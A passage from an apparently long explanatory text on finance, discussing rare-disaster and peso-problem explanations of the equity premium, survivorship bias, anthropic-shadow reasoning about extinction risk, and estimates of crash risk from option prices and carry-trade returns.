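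Defenders who make this reply accept much of the criticism. Barro and Jin later described the single-year jump as unrealistic, and said that a γ of 6.4 might be unrealistically high. But Ghosh and Julliard tested only the standard preferences. They defended this choice by pointing out that earlier disaster models gave nearly the same premium with either kind of preferences. That holds when disasters last one year but not when they last six. So the disagreement is now less about history than about whether people are as willing to shift consumption over time as an elasticity of 2 implies.

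### Would the puzzle have appeared at all?

In another argument, Ghosh and Julliard supposed that disasters do explain the premium and that the American record contains too few of them. They then asked how often a record of that length would look as puzzling as the real one.

They set γ to 10 and found the probabilities closest to equal weights that would make the puzzle disappear. These did not involve extreme events. The probability of a year with a stock market crash rose from 21 to 28 percent, and that of a recession year from 37.5 to about 41 percent. They then drew 10,000 artificial histories from the reweighted years. In the real data, shares earned 5.9 percentage points a year more than a γ of 10 can explain. Only 2.18 percent of the artificial histories had a gap that large, or 1.84 percent with a second way of choosing the weights. They concluded that anyone who accepts the disaster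 explanation should also believe that the puzzle itself is a rare event.

This simulation largely repeats the earlier test. The reweighted years have no puzzle on average, by design, so the simulation measures how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one. The test that rejected a γ of 10 had already measured nearly the same thing. The artificial histories also contain only years that happened in the United States. In Barro's model, most of the premium comes from disasters of at least 45 percent, which occurred ten times in 3,500 country-years. If Barro's distribution is right, an 80-year record has about an 80 percent chance of containing none of them.

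Branger, Kraft and Meinerding (2014), in *The Dynamics of Crises and the Equity Premium*, responded to both criticisms with a model that has no single large disaster. In its main version, every drop in consumption is 5 percent. In good times, the chance of a drop is about 10 percent a year, and four out of five of these drops start a crisis. A crisis lasts 1.4 years on average and brings about two further drops a year. A typical crisis therefore contains three or four drops, which together cut consumption by about 17 percent before counting normal growth.

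The drop that starts a crisis cuts share prices by 29 percent on the day, much more than 5 percent. Dividends fall by about 10 percent because companies have debt, and the price of each dollar of dividends falls by another 21 percent because investors now expect more drops. With a γ of 6 and an elasticity of 2, the expected premium is 6.9 points in good times and 8.2 points overall. If crises started separately from the drops, the premium in good times would be only 5.0 points, because investors fear two losses at once more than the same losses on different days.

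Branger and colleagues fitted the drops to 4,933 yearly observations from 42 countries, without using share prices. In those data, slumps of exactly four years are twice as common as they would be if each year were independent of the last, and the model reproduces most of this clustering. They also simulated share returns and reported that the average matched the historical premium even in samples with several crashes. They gave no figure comparable to Ghosh and Julliard's 2.18 percent, but the premium in their model clearly does not depend on a lucky sample. A sample of good times with no drops would have a premium of about 9.4 percentage points, of which 2.5 would be a peso effect. But crises start about once every 12.5 years, so the chance of 50 years without one is less than 2 percent.

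The model therefore answers the objection by making the events common. Ghosh and Julliard had suggested looking to recessions instead of disasters, and a crisis every dozen years is closer to that suggestion than to Rietz's crashes. Option prices also seem to imply smaller and more frequent falls than Barro assumed. But the result again depends on the preferences assumed. When Branger and colleagues used standard preferences, with an elasticity of one-sixth, the overall premium fell from 8.2 points to 1.2.

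### Dark matter

Critics also object that an event nobody has seen can be used to explain anything. Suppose a catastrophe would cut consumption by 90 percent. With a γ of 4 and safe bills, it would produce a premium of 7 points if people expected it once in about 129,000 years. It would also lower the bill return to about 4.9 percent, not far from Barro's 3.5 percent. If people expected it once in 64,000 years, the premium would be 14 points. Nobody could use the historical record to tell these two rates apart, or to show that either is wrong.

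In a 2008 lecture, the economist John Campbell called rare disasters "dark matter for economists" because researchers infer them from their effect on prices, much as astronomers infer unseen matter from the motion of stars. In *Measuring “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models*, Chen, Dou and Kogan (2019) measure how much a model relies on such inference. They estimate the model's parameters twice, first from economic data alone and then from the same data together with asset prices, assuming that the model's account of prices is correct. Their measure is based on how much adding prices improves the precision of the estimates, for the combination of parameters that gains the most. It is roughly the number of times longer the economic record would have to be to give the same precision without prices.

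Their simplest example has no disasters. A share's price depends on how fast its dividends will grow. If investors require a return of 3 percent, the price is 33 times the dividend when dividends do not grow and 46 times when they grow by 0.8 percent a year. When dividends vary by 4 percent a year, a century of data can barely distinguish these growth rates. A researcher who sees a price of 46 times dividends can therefore always say that investors expected 0.8 percent growth, and nobody could use the dividend record to refute this. The measure is about 84 in this example. Even if the model's price ratio were wrong by six standard errors, the best possible test would detect the mistake less than one time in ten.

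Wachter's model, in which the probability of disaster rises and falls, scores about 1,490. This means economists would need a record about 1,490 times as long to learn as much from the economy alone as they can infer from prices using the model. Chen and colleagues then changed two of the model's numbers, so that half of any rise in the probability remains after about four years instead of about ten, and the probability varies more from year to year. Their version scores only 81, though both versions match average returns and their volatility reasonably well.

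The persistence of the danger is the hardest part of the theory to check, with a score of 262. The average probability of disaster and the typical size of a disaster, considered one at a time, each score about 2 or less, so the historical record is nearly as informative about them as asset prices are. Barro measured the frequency and size of disasters from history before he looked at prices, which is close to the procedure Chen and colleagues recommend for fragile models. Models in which fear changes over time can explain more about the stock market, but only with assumptions that are hard to test against the historical record.

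A model with a high score can still be right, and if it is, prices contain information that the economic record lacks. Scores also depend on what the researcher treats as known. Wachter's version scores 446,000 if the researcher fixes γ in advance instead of estimating it. Chen and colleagues therefore advise using the score to compare versions of one model, not to choose between theories.

The score is more troubling for the assumption behind every peso explanation, which is that investors know the probabilities. In an early draft, Chen, Dou and Kogan (2013) argued that this assumption becomes harder to defend when a model's success depends on numbers that are difficult to estimate. With a century of data, a score of 1,490 means that investors would have needed about 149,000 years of experience to learn what the model assumes they know. They could have some other source of knowledge, but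 the model does not specify one. Chen, Dou and Kogan (2017) summarized the usual defense in a talk: the data do not reject the assumed values, and the values help to explain prices. But failure to reject the values is almost no evidence for them when the test has little power, and it is circular to justify them by the prices they help to explain.

The problem may be worse for assets that pay far in the future. In *Rare States and Long-Run Pricing*, Lu and Stachurski (2026) studied economies that seldom enter a disaster and eventually leave it. Rare disasters may hardly affect the price of a payment due next year, but they can dominate the price of a distant one. With disaster frequencies and durations based on Barro's and Nakamura's work, the part of the price associated with disasters was roughly 95 percent of the value of a fixed payment due in 25 years, even when the economy began in normal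 times. If disasters are rarer, this part takes over later, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. Going from one disaster in 100 years to one in 1,000 adds about as many years as going from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, so a disaster too rare to estimate can still determine most of a long-term price.

### What would count against a disaster explanation

The claim that investors fear a catastrophe is untestable unless it specifies the kind of event, takes the event's size and frequency from a source other than the premium, and predicts something else as well. The versions based on wars and depressions meet this standard fairly well, and some evidence has already weakened them. For example, better data on how disasters unfold raised the risk aversion they need (γ) from about 4 to about 6. If further work raised it above 10, most economists would reject the explanation,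 as they would any other theory that needed so much risk aversion.

The disaster explanation would also be weaker if real interest rates did not fall when people clearly feared a war or depression, as Mehra and Prescott argued. Evidence that government bills usually lose as much as shares in the worst disasters would weaken it too.

Another test compares different kinds of shares. If fear of disaster determines returns, the shares that would lose the most in a disaster should earn the most in normal times. Ghosh and Julliard ran this test on ten groups of American companies sorted by their recent returns. With every year counted equally, differences in consumption risk explained 79 percent of the differences in average return between the groups, although the effect was larger than the standard model allows. When they gave bad years enough extra weight to account for the overall premium, the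 figure fell to 0.1 percent. Nearly all shares fall together in a crash, so giving crashes more weight makes the groups look equally risky.

Gabaix's model addresses this objection because it lets losses in a disaster differ between companies. *Disaster Resilience and Asset Prices* (2020) applied a similar idea to the COVID-19 pandemic, and argued that models of share returns will have to include each company's exposure to such an event. This reply is stronger if researchers can measure the exposure before the disaster, for example from how much of a company's work requires people to be in the same place. If they infer it from the returns they want to explain, the dark matter objection applies again.

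## Records that exist only because the disaster did not happen

Survivorship bias is the error that results from studying only the cases that escaped disaster. An economist who picks a stock market in advance and follows it for a century may happen to see no collapse. An economist who looks today for a market with a century of unbroken prices is certain to see none, because a market that collapsed would not have qualified. The first economist can fix the problem by waiting. Peso prices, for example, continued after August 1976, and a few more months of data included the devaluation. Waiting doesn't help the second economist, because more data selected in the same way will also leave out the collapses.

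### A hundred markets

Imagine 100 stock markets, each with a 1 percent chance every year of a collapse that wipes out shareholders. In any other year, shares return 5 percent. The true average return is 3.95 percent a year (0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395). After a century, about 37 markets remain, and each has returned exactly 5 percent a year. A dollar invested in one of them has grown to $131.50. But someone who put a dollar into each of the 100 markets has only about $48 for every dollar invested, because about 63 of the markets collapsed.

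After 200 years about 13 markets remain, and their average return is still 5 percent. If returns also varied for ordinary reasons, a longer record would average out that variation and make the researcher more confident in the wrong figure.

The survivors' records also contain no information about the risk. If the chance of collapse were 3 percent a year, about five of 100 markets would last the century, and their records would be just as clean. To estimate the risk, a researcher has to know how many markets there were at the start.

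Longer records can make the bias worse. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues studied American mutual funds between 1962 and 1995 and found that leaving out closed funds raised average returns by 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples, but by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. A likely reason is that funds tend to close after several bad years, so the survivors in a short sample still include many failing funds that a longer sample would exclude.

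### Returns that come from surviving

In *Survival*, Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) pointed out that research on financial returns usually takes for granted that the asset survived long enough to be studied. One of their examples was the stock split, in which a company replaces each share with several cheaper ones. Companies usually do this after their share price has risen, so a sample of splits leaves out companies whose prices fell. This selection is enough to explain why prices appear to climb before companies announce a split.

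In one model of a whole market, the market closes for good if its price ever falls to a lower limit. Suppose the logarithm of the price has no trend and a standard deviation of 20 percent a year, and the limit is half the starting price. About 27 percent of such markets last a century. The price starts 0.69 above the limit in logarithms. Because there is no trend, the average distance above the limit must still be 0.69 after a century, counting closed markets as zero. The survivors must therefore average 0.69/0.27, or about 2.56. Their average rise of about 1.9 percent a year comes entirely from leaving out the failures.

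The rise is fastest in the early years, when prices are still close to the limit and only markets with a run of good luck escape it, and it is larger in more volatile markets. With a standard deviation of 30 percent, only 18 percent of markets survive, and their prices rise by 3.1 percent a year. A researcher comparing survivors would conclude that investors had been rewarded for taking risk, though in this example there was no such reward.

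*Is The United States A Lucky Survivor* (van Binsbergen, Hua and Wachter, 2020) says that Brown and his coauthors showed that survival alone could account for the American equity premium. In the example above, nearly three-quarters of the markets fail, but the effect of survival still falls well short of that premium, which is about 6 points.

### The American market and the others

Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 countries. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation, the most of any country. The median for the other countries was 0.8 percent. These figures leave out dividends, so they understate what shareholders earned in every country.

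The best of 39 markets will always be above the median, so the gap of 3.5 points does not measure survivorship bias. If all 39 had the same true return and moved independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percent a year, luck alone would put the best of them almost 5 points a year above average over 75 years. Real markets move partly together, which reduces this figure, and many of the records were shorter, which raises it. Still, the comparison is little evidence that American shares had better prospects in 1921 than other shares, and it is a good reason not to use the best market's return to estimate what investors expected.

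An earlier version of the study, *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (NBER, 1997), measured the effect of failed markets more directly. A world index that counted each market only since its last interruption rose by 5.35 percent a year. Including the failed markets, and assuming their shareholders lost half their money, reduced this to 4.74 percent. Prices had dropped by 27 percent on average in the year before a market closed for good, so records that begin after an interruption miss both the closure and the fall before it.

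### How much of the premium is survival?

In *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, Li and Xu (2002) derived a general relationship between a market's chance of surviving and the size of the bias, and concluded that a large bias requires an unrealistically high chance of failure. Among the 100 markets, survivors' returns are too high by about the yearly chance of collapse, so a bias of 6 points would require a chance of about 6 percent a year. At that rate, only about one market in 500 would last a century. In the data that van Binsbergen and colleagues collected from 55 countries, almost half the markets stopped trading at some point, often only for a few months. Even if half of all markets had failed completely within a century, the bias would be only 0.7 points a year.

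Mehra and Prescott objected that the equity premium is the difference between the returns on stocks and government debt, and that survival inflates both. French government debt lost nearly 90 percent of its value in the 1920s, and the German hyperinflation wiped out almost all the value of bonds in marks. Russian and Chinese bondholders fared similarly after their revolutions. In the 1980s, the Mexican government converted dollar debts into pesos during rapid inflation and restricted withdrawals. If lenders lose as much as shareholders whenever a market fails, leaving out the failures hardly changes the gap between their returns. The examples support the objection for the worst collapses, but share prices can also fall by half without a default on government debt.

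The longest international record comes from the economists Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton. CFA Institute recounts that critics faulted their first dataset for leaving out markets that went bust, such as Russia's. The economists later added Russia, China and Austria, which helped lower the average real return on world shares from 5.4 to 5 percent a year, according to The Economist's *Beware of bias* (2013). Part of the drop came from a new weighting that gave the United States a smaller share of the index, since American shares returned 6.3 percent a year between 1900 and 2012, compared with 4.4 percent for the rest of the world.

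The equity premium also appears outside the United States. *The worldwide equity premium* (Dimson, 2006) estimated it at 4.7 percentage points a year over bills for 17 countries combined, across 106 years. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) found that shares beat bonds and bills in all 21 countries with continuous histories since 1900. The 21-country result is weaker evidence than it seems, because markets that failed lack continuous histories and are therefore excluded.

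CBS News reported an estimate that survivorship adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the premium on a world index. This is believable, because an investor who owns every market loses little when one fails. If a market worth 5 percent of the world total becomes worthless, the world's average return over a century falls by about 0.05 percentage points a year. But someone who invests in a single country cannot know beforehand that it will do as well as the United States has. Van Binsbergen and colleagues note that in 1920 Argentina was among the ten richest countries and its growth exceeded Canada's.

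They therefore asked what an American investor should have believed about crashes at home after watching the rest of the world. They defined a crash as a year in which shares lose more than 30 percent in real dollar terms, and counted communist nationalizations as total losses. The investor assumes that each country's crash risk comes from one common distribution and learns its shape from all the countries together. The estimate for a country is then roughly

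(its crashes + a) / (its years of data + a + b),

the same formula as for the beta priors used with event-free records, except that a and b now come from other countries' experience instead of from judgment.

American shares crashed in 5 percent of years, while the estimated rate for an average country was 9.25 percent. The investor's estimate for the United States was 6.43 percent, which is the result of adding about 50 years of crashes at the average rate to the American record. Switzerland had no crashes in a century, but its estimated risk is still above zero. Morocco had none either, and its estimate is higher because its record is shorter.

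Van Binsbergen and colleagues concluded that luck accounted for about 2 of the 6 percentage points of equity premium that American investors earned. About half of this came from crashes that did not happen. The other half came from share prices rising as calm years led investors to think the United States was safer. The published version, *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor* (van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues, 2025), also attributed about a third of the premium to survivorship.

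This is compatible with Li and Xu's result, since a market can be lucky without having been close to extinction. It is also larger than the peso effect in Barro's model, which was about 0.3 points before accounting for company debt, partly because it includes the gains from learning. Those gains are the less certain half because they require share prices to rise when the danger of disaster falls. Whether prices do so depends on the preferences assumed, as in Wachter's model. Either way, about two-thirds of the premium still needs another explanation.

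### The worst disasters are missing from the data

The national output and consumption records that economists use to study disasters have a similar gap. Statisticians may stop collecting figures when a government collapses or an enemy occupies the country. Wang and Xiao (2019), in *Estimation and Inference about Tail Features with Tail Censored Data*, examined the disaster data of Barro and Ursúa, which contain 157 falls of more than 10 percent among roughly 5,000 yearly observations. Figures are missing for Greece, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore during the Second World War.

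Four missing cases are less than 0.1 percent of the observations and would hardly affect an estimate of normal growth, but an estimate of the tail depends on the largest values. Wang and Xiao simulated samples of 5,000 observations from several heavy-tailed distributions and hid the top 0.1 percent. For one distribution, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 73 percent of the time with one standard method and 45 percent with another. The errors tended to make the tail look too thin.

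Their method requires only the number of missing observations, not their sizes. It assumes that the four missing falls were larger than any recorded one and finds the tails that would fit both the missing and the observed falls. A standard method without this correction puts the tail exponent, α, between about 6 and 8. The corrected estimate is between 1 and 1.75, which means a much heavier tail.

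The risk aversion γ needed to explain the equity premium then falls to about 0.75, from Barro and Jin's earlier estimate of 3. Barro and Jin had concluded that the missing observations probably caused only a small bias, because there could be only a few. Wang and Xiao's result undermines that argument, since a few missing observations can cause a large bias if they are the largest.

The new figures create a different problem for the disaster explanation, because the premium in Barro and Jin's model is finite only if γ is below α. With an α of at most 1.75, anyone with a γ in the usual range of 2 to 5 would demand an infinite premium. The correction may also be too strong. It assumes that all four missing disasters were worse than every recorded one, but Barro's first dataset did include Greece, with a wartime loss of 64 percent, the same as Germany's. The safest conclusion is that the historical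 data cannot determine the tail's thickness, and that ignoring the gaps makes the tail look thinner than it is.

### Disasters that leave no observers

Historians can at least list the countries whose figures are missing. After a disaster that killed everyone, nobody would be left to make the list. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions, look rarer than they are. Their argument has four premises:

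1. Scientists estimate how often such catastrophes happen from traces of past ones on Earth.
2. Anyone who studies those traces lives on a planet where observers exist now.
3. The more severe a catastrophe is, and the more recent, the less likely it is that observers would exist now if it had happened.
4. Severe catastrophes are therefore rarer in the histories that observers can study than in all the histories that could have occurred.

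"Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that estimates of catastrophic risk based on Earth's past are too low, and that the worst catastrophes are the most underestimated. The missing part of the record, called the anthropic shadow, consists of catastrophes that would have prevented us from existing. Our existence means that none of these happened in the past, but it doesn't make them less likely in the future.

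If a catastrophe had probability P of happening in some past period, and observers would exist now with probability Q if it had, then the share of histories with observers that contain the catastrophe is

PQ / (PQ + 1 − P).

Suppose a catastrophe has probability P, and observers survive it with probability Q but are certain to exist if it does not happen. If P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent, the catastrophe happened in only 9 percent of the cases where observers exist. As Q approaches zero, so does that share, for any P below 100 percent.

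The formula is correct, but critics dispute what follows from it. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow does not bias estimates from the historical record the way survivorship bias does. The main problem with the correction is that it leaves out the fact that anyone survived, which is also evidence about the risk.

Suppose each eruption of a certain size leaves humanity a 10 percent chance of surviving, and the true rate of such eruptions is either one or ten per million years. Geologists find exactly one in the past million years. In histories where humanity survives, eruptions appear at only a tenth of their true rate, an effect called the anthropic shadow. The average number in those histories is therefore 0.1 if the true rate is one and 1 if it is ten. Given that humanity survived, a single eruption is about four times as likely if the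 true rate is ten, so the record favors the higher rate.

But humanity would have had a 41 percent chance of surviving the million years at the lower rate and only about a 0.01 percent chance at the higher one, which makes survival roughly 3,300 times as likely at the lower rate. Together, the two facts favor the lower rate by about 810 to 1. A geologist who had never heard of the anthropic shadow and just counted one eruption in a million years would get exactly the same ratio, because the shadow and the evidence from survival cancel out.

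Humanity's survival is evidence that the risk was low, even though nobody could have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who is still alive after many expert marksmen have fired. The prisoner could not have observed being killed, but still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that survival is more like the catch from a fishing net described by the physicist Arthur Eddington. The net cannot catch small fish, so a catch of large fish is no evidence that the lake has no small ones. But the net would bring up large fish whether or not there were small ones, whereas humanity would probably not have survived if the risk had been high.

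The reply is stronger if the universe contains a huge number of planets where observers could evolve. Some planets would then escape disaster even if the risk were high, just as some of the 100 markets survive whether the chance of collapse is 1 or 3 percent. People therefore learn almost nothing about the risk from the fact that somebody somewhere survived, but they learn a good deal from the fact that their own planet did. Philosophers disagree about which description to use. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who exist, which can remove the evidence from survival if the universe is large enough. Adding the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to theories on which more observers exist, restores that evidence.

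Even when a disaster would have left no observers, those who do exist can learn about its frequency from how late they appeared. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, in *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?* (2005), considered cosmic events that would destroy whole planets, and accepted that Earth's survival was not in itself evidence against them. If such events were common, however, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction became likely. Tegmark and Bostrom used Earth's relatively late formation to calculate, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such events strike a planet less than once in a billion years on average.

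An unbroken record of human survival is evidence of low risk, provided that the danger was present for most of the record. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall made this argument about the risk of natural extinction in 2019. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million. Choosing this species introduces some ordinary survivorship bias, since other humans, including the Neanderthals, died out. The remedy, as with stock markets, is to include the failures, and Neanderthals also lasted for hundreds of thousands of years.

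The same record is nearly useless for newer dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and humanity's survival over that time puts an upper bound of about 3.6 percent a year on the risk of extinction by nuclear war. Even at half that rate, extinction within 40 years would be more likely than not.

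## Estimating the missing event from option prices and regime-switching models

When a record contains no disaster, economists can sometimes look at what people pay to insure against one. A put option on a share index gives its owner the right to sell the index at a set price, called the strike, on a future date. If the index stands at 100 and the strike is 70, the option pays nothing unless the index falls by more than 30 percent. Its price shows what investors will pay for that protection, even if the index has never fallen that far in the available data.

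### One price, two probabilities

An investor can combine two put options with neighboring strikes into a position that pays only in a crash. Suppose the investor buys a put with a strike of 71 and sells one with a strike of 70. The pair pays exactly one dollar if the index ends below 70 and nothing if it ends above 71. If the pair costs 2 cents, that is the price of a dollar delivered in a crash.

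It is tempting to read 2 cents as a 2 percent probability, but that is right only if a dollar is worth as much to people after a crash as at other times. Backus, Chernov and Martin (2009), in *Disasters implied by equity index options*, give the adjustment for a single size of disaster. If p is the true probability and a dollar is worth m times as much in the crash, then, ignoring interest, the price is

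p × m / (1 − p + p × m).

Suppose a claim that pays a dollar if a crash happens within a year has a price of 2 cents. If a dollar is worth the same in a crash as it is today (m = 1), that price implies a crash once in 50 years. If consumption would fall by 40 percent in a crash and risk aversion, γ, is 4, a dollar would be worth 7.7 times as much, and the same price implies an annual crash probability, p, of only 0.26 percent, or a crash once in about 380 years. If consumption would fall by 64 percent, m is 59.5 and the price implies a crash once in about 2,900 years.

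Economists call the unadjusted 2 percent the risk-neutral probability, because it would be the true probability if nobody minded risk. They can estimate risk-neutral probabilities fairly directly from option prices, but to convert them to true probabilities they also need a value for m, which option prices don't provide.

Changes in the probability are easier to measure than its level. If the price doubles to 4 cents, the estimate of p roughly doubles whether m is 1 or 7.7, as long as m has not changed. Barro and Liao (2019) used puts with very low strikes to track the probability of disaster from 1983 to 2018. They found that it peaked during the 2008–2009 financial crisis and that the probabilities in different countries moved closely together. But m may well rise in a crisis too, in which case part of the peak reflects a greater need for money rather than a higher probability of disaster.

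### Smaller and more frequent disasters

Since the crash of October 1987, puts with low strikes have cost more than they would if share returns followed a normal distribution. Investors are evidently paying for protection against something like a disaster. Backus, Chernov and Martin (2011) asked whether it is the same kind of disaster Barro found in the international record.

Backus and colleagues described both the international record and the option prices with one model, in which growth has an ordinary part and occasional sudden jumps. For the international record they chose round figures close to Barro's. For the options they began with published estimates for the S&P 500 index between 1987 and 2003. If investors did not mind risk, those option prices would imply about 1.5 jumps a year, with an average drop in share prices of 4.8 percent. Shares vary about 4.3 times as much as consumption,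 so they divided the size of the jumps by 4.3. Removing the extra pessimism that risk aversion adds to option prices then made the estimated jumps both rarer and smaller.

| | International record | Option prices |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps in consumption per year | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| Average jump, in logarithms | −0.30 | −0.006 |
| Yearly chance of growth at least 3 standard deviations below average | 0.90 percent | 0.86 percent |
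| Yearly chance of growth at least 5 standard deviations below average | 0.79 percent | 0.02 percent |
| γ needed to match the equity premium | 5.4 | 10.1 |

Three standard deviations below average means a fall in consumption of about 8 percent, and five means a fall of about 14 percent. The two sources give similar probabilities for the smaller fall, but option prices imply that the larger one is about 40 times less likely than the other source does. Barro's explanation of the equity premium depends on falls much larger than 14 percent. Without them, γ has to rise to 10 to explain the premium, which is the top of the range that Mehra and Prescott allowed.

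Backus and colleagues also made the comparison in the other direction, calculating what options would cost if the international record were the right guide. Puts with very low strikes would be more expensive, relative to other options, than they actually are, and options with strikes near the current index would be cheaper.

The number of jumps in the table is less certain than it looks. Like the discount on peso futures, the option prices determined only the product of the jumps' frequency and their average size. The frequency in the original estimates came from share returns, which contain many small jumps and few enormous ones. A model with a single kind of jump, fitted to those returns, assigns little probability to a once-a-century catastrophe. Backus and colleagues considered adding a second, rarer kind, but cited work by David Bates in which it did not help explain American share returns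 from 1926 to 2006. This finding offers little reassurance because it comes from the record of one fortunate country.

Investors in American options may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that the United States is safer than the average country in Barro's data. In that case the option prices and the international record could both be accurate.

In *Option Prices in a Model with Stochastic Disaster Risk*, Seo and Wachter (2013) argued that option prices no longer conflict with large, rare disasters if the probability of disaster changes over time, as in Wachter's earlier model. Changes in that probability make share prices volatile even in years without a disaster, which raises the prices of the ordinary options that Barro's disasters would leave too cheap. But Chen and colleagues found the persistence of these changes the hardest quantity to check against the historical record.

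The high average returns from selling options also suggest that the simple model is missing something. To explain them, the value of a dollar must differ far more between good and bad times than the equity premium alone requires. By Backus and colleagues' measure, the variation implied by options was 17 times as great as in their disaster model. In the 2009 draft, the risk aversion implied by option prices was about 3.5 when shares rose by 10 percent and 14 when they fell by 10 percent. If people dislike losses that much more than a constant γ allows, option prices exaggerate the probability of a crash by more than the standard adjustment removes.

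### The carry trade with and without insurance

Currencies offer a cleaner test because traders can buy protection against losses on the carry trade, the strategy whose profits economists are trying to explain. In this trade, an investor borrows in currencies with low interest rates and lends in currencies with high ones. Savers who changed dollars into pesos before August 1976 were doing a simple version of it.

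Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues revised *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (2008) in 2010 to include the financial crisis. A carry trade spread equally over 20 currencies earned an average of 4.8 percent a year between 1976 and 2009, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percent. American shares earned 5.8 percent above the Treasury bill rate but were three times as volatile. The trade's profits were not significantly correlated with share returns, consumption growth or any other usual measure of risk, so an ordinary risk premium does not explain them.

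Burnside and colleagues then compared two versions of the trade, using six currencies with good option data from 1987 to 2009. The unhedged trader bought high-interest currencies and sold low-interest ones in the forward market. The hedged trader also bought an option against each currency moving the wrong way. The unhedged trade earned 2.96 percent a year and the hedged one 1.58 percent, or 1.21 percent after the cost of trading the options. About half of the profit remained even though the hedged trader could no longer suffer a large loss.

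The comparison makes it possible to estimate the loss in an event that is not in the data. Neither trade requires any money at the start, so the average gain in months without the event, G, must balance the loss in the event, L, after weighting each by its probability and by the value of a dollar:

(1 − p) × G = p × m × L.

The same equation holds for the hedged trade, with the same p and m. Dividing one equation by the other removes both unknowns, leaving

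unhedged loss = hedged loss × (unhedged gain / hedged gain).

Every term on the right-hand side of the equation is observable. The hedged trader could lose at most about 1.05 percent in a month, roughly the cost of the option. Average gains were 0.25 percent a month unhedged and 0.13 percent hedged, which implies an unhedged loss of about 2 percent. After adjusting for ordinary risk, Burnside and colleagues estimated the loss at 2.2 percent, with a standard error of 0.6. A second set of option prices raised the estimate to about 4 percent.

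These losses are small. The broader carry trade lost 8.9 percent in March 1991 alone, a month nobody regards as a catastrophe. Such a small loss can explain the profits traders have earned only if a dollar is extremely valuable when the missing event happens. Burnside and colleagues took p, 1.7 percent a year, from Nakamura and colleagues and found that m is about 93. They concluded that the event behind the carry trade is a moderate loss at a terrible time rather than a currency crash.

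That conclusion reversed the one in the first version of the study, where Burnside and Eichenbaum and their coauthors had found no significant difference between hedged and unhedged returns and argued that a peso problem could not be a major cause of the profits. Their argument works against a peso event that consists of a huge loss, since insurance would then have removed most of the return, but not against one in which a small loss hurts badly, because a hedged trader suffers a small loss too.

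An m of 93 is hard to believe if it describes ordinary consumers. With a γ of 4, consumption would have to fall by about 68 percent, more than in any of Barro's original 60 disasters. Assuming a more frequent event lowers m, but even at a probability of 1.1 percent a month, the highest that leaves a 5 percent chance of the event being absent from the study's sample, m is still about 12. That implies a 46 percent fall in consumption every seven or eight years. The estimate of 93 also has a standard error of 47.5, so the data barely rule out an event in which a dollar has its normal value. An m this high is more plausible if it describes banks and funds that urgently need cash in a crisis, but the study does not test this.

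Burnside and colleagues acknowledged that some pair of values for L and m can always explain the profits, so they checked their estimates by repeating the exercise with American shares. The shares returned 6.87 percent a year above the bill rate without insurance and lost 4.79 percent a year with it. From these returns they estimated a loss on shares of 18.8 percent in the month of the event and an m of 68, which is not significantly different from the earlier estimate of 93. The agreement is some evidence that one event lies behind both sets of returns. It is not evidence that m is really that large, because changing the assumed p moves both estimates in the same direction.

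The autumn of 2008 also raises a difficulty. Shares lost 18.5 percent in October and the broader carry trade lost 4.2 percent in September, about as much as each is supposed to lose in the missing event, but Burnside and colleagues treated those months as normal. The event they have in mind must therefore differ from the worst financial crisis in decades almost entirely in how much people need money, which nobody can observe.

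### How much of the carry trade is crash risk?

The options that Burnside and colleagues used had strikes close to the current exchange rate, so they paid out after ordinary bad months as well as crashes. Jurek's *Crash-Neutral Currency Carry Trades* (2014) studied the G10 major currencies from 1990 to 2012 using options that pay only after larger moves. With these options, the difference between hedged and unhedged returns is closer to the price of crash insurance alone. That difference accounted for at most a third of the carry trade's profits, and Jurek concluded that peso problems do not explain the high returns.

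Jurek's result is compatible with the revised view of Burnside and colleagues. An option that pays only after a large move does not protect a trader who loses 2 percent in a month when cash is desperately short. Jurek's test therefore limits the importance of currency crashes but does not rule out the other kind of peso event, a modest loss when cash is scarce.

Farhi, Fraiberger and colleagues, in *Crash Risk in Currency Markets*, attributed somewhat more to disasters. Their model includes both ordinary and disaster risk, and can be estimated from exchange rates and option prices even when the sample contains no disaster. They found that disaster risk made up more than a third of the risk premium on currencies in advanced countries between 1996 and 2011, and that option prices have clearly reflected fear of a crash in high-interest currencies only since the autumn of 2008. If traders feared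 a crash before then, they were not paying much to insure against it, although the carry trade had been profitable for decades.

These estimates all assume that options are fairly priced. Caballero and Doyle argued in *Carry Trade and Systemic Risk* that currency options have been a cheap form of insurance against systemic risk. If they are right, the hedged trade earned too much, so the gap between hedged and unhedged returns understates fair compensation for crash risk, and one-third is no longer an upper limit.

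### Learning about one regime from another

Options exist only for things that many people trade. Where there are no options, economists can sometimes study a feared regime using data from another period when it was in force.

Lewis did this for American interest rates. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve stopped holding short-term rates near a target and began to control bank reserves. The average rate on one-month dollar deposits rose from 7.6 percent in the mid-1970s to 15.3 percent. Newspapers speculated that political pressure would force the Federal Reserve to return to its old policy, and in late 1982 it did. In between, people who held three-month deposits earned less than those who held three one-month deposits in a row, as would happen if traders kept expecting a return to lower rates.

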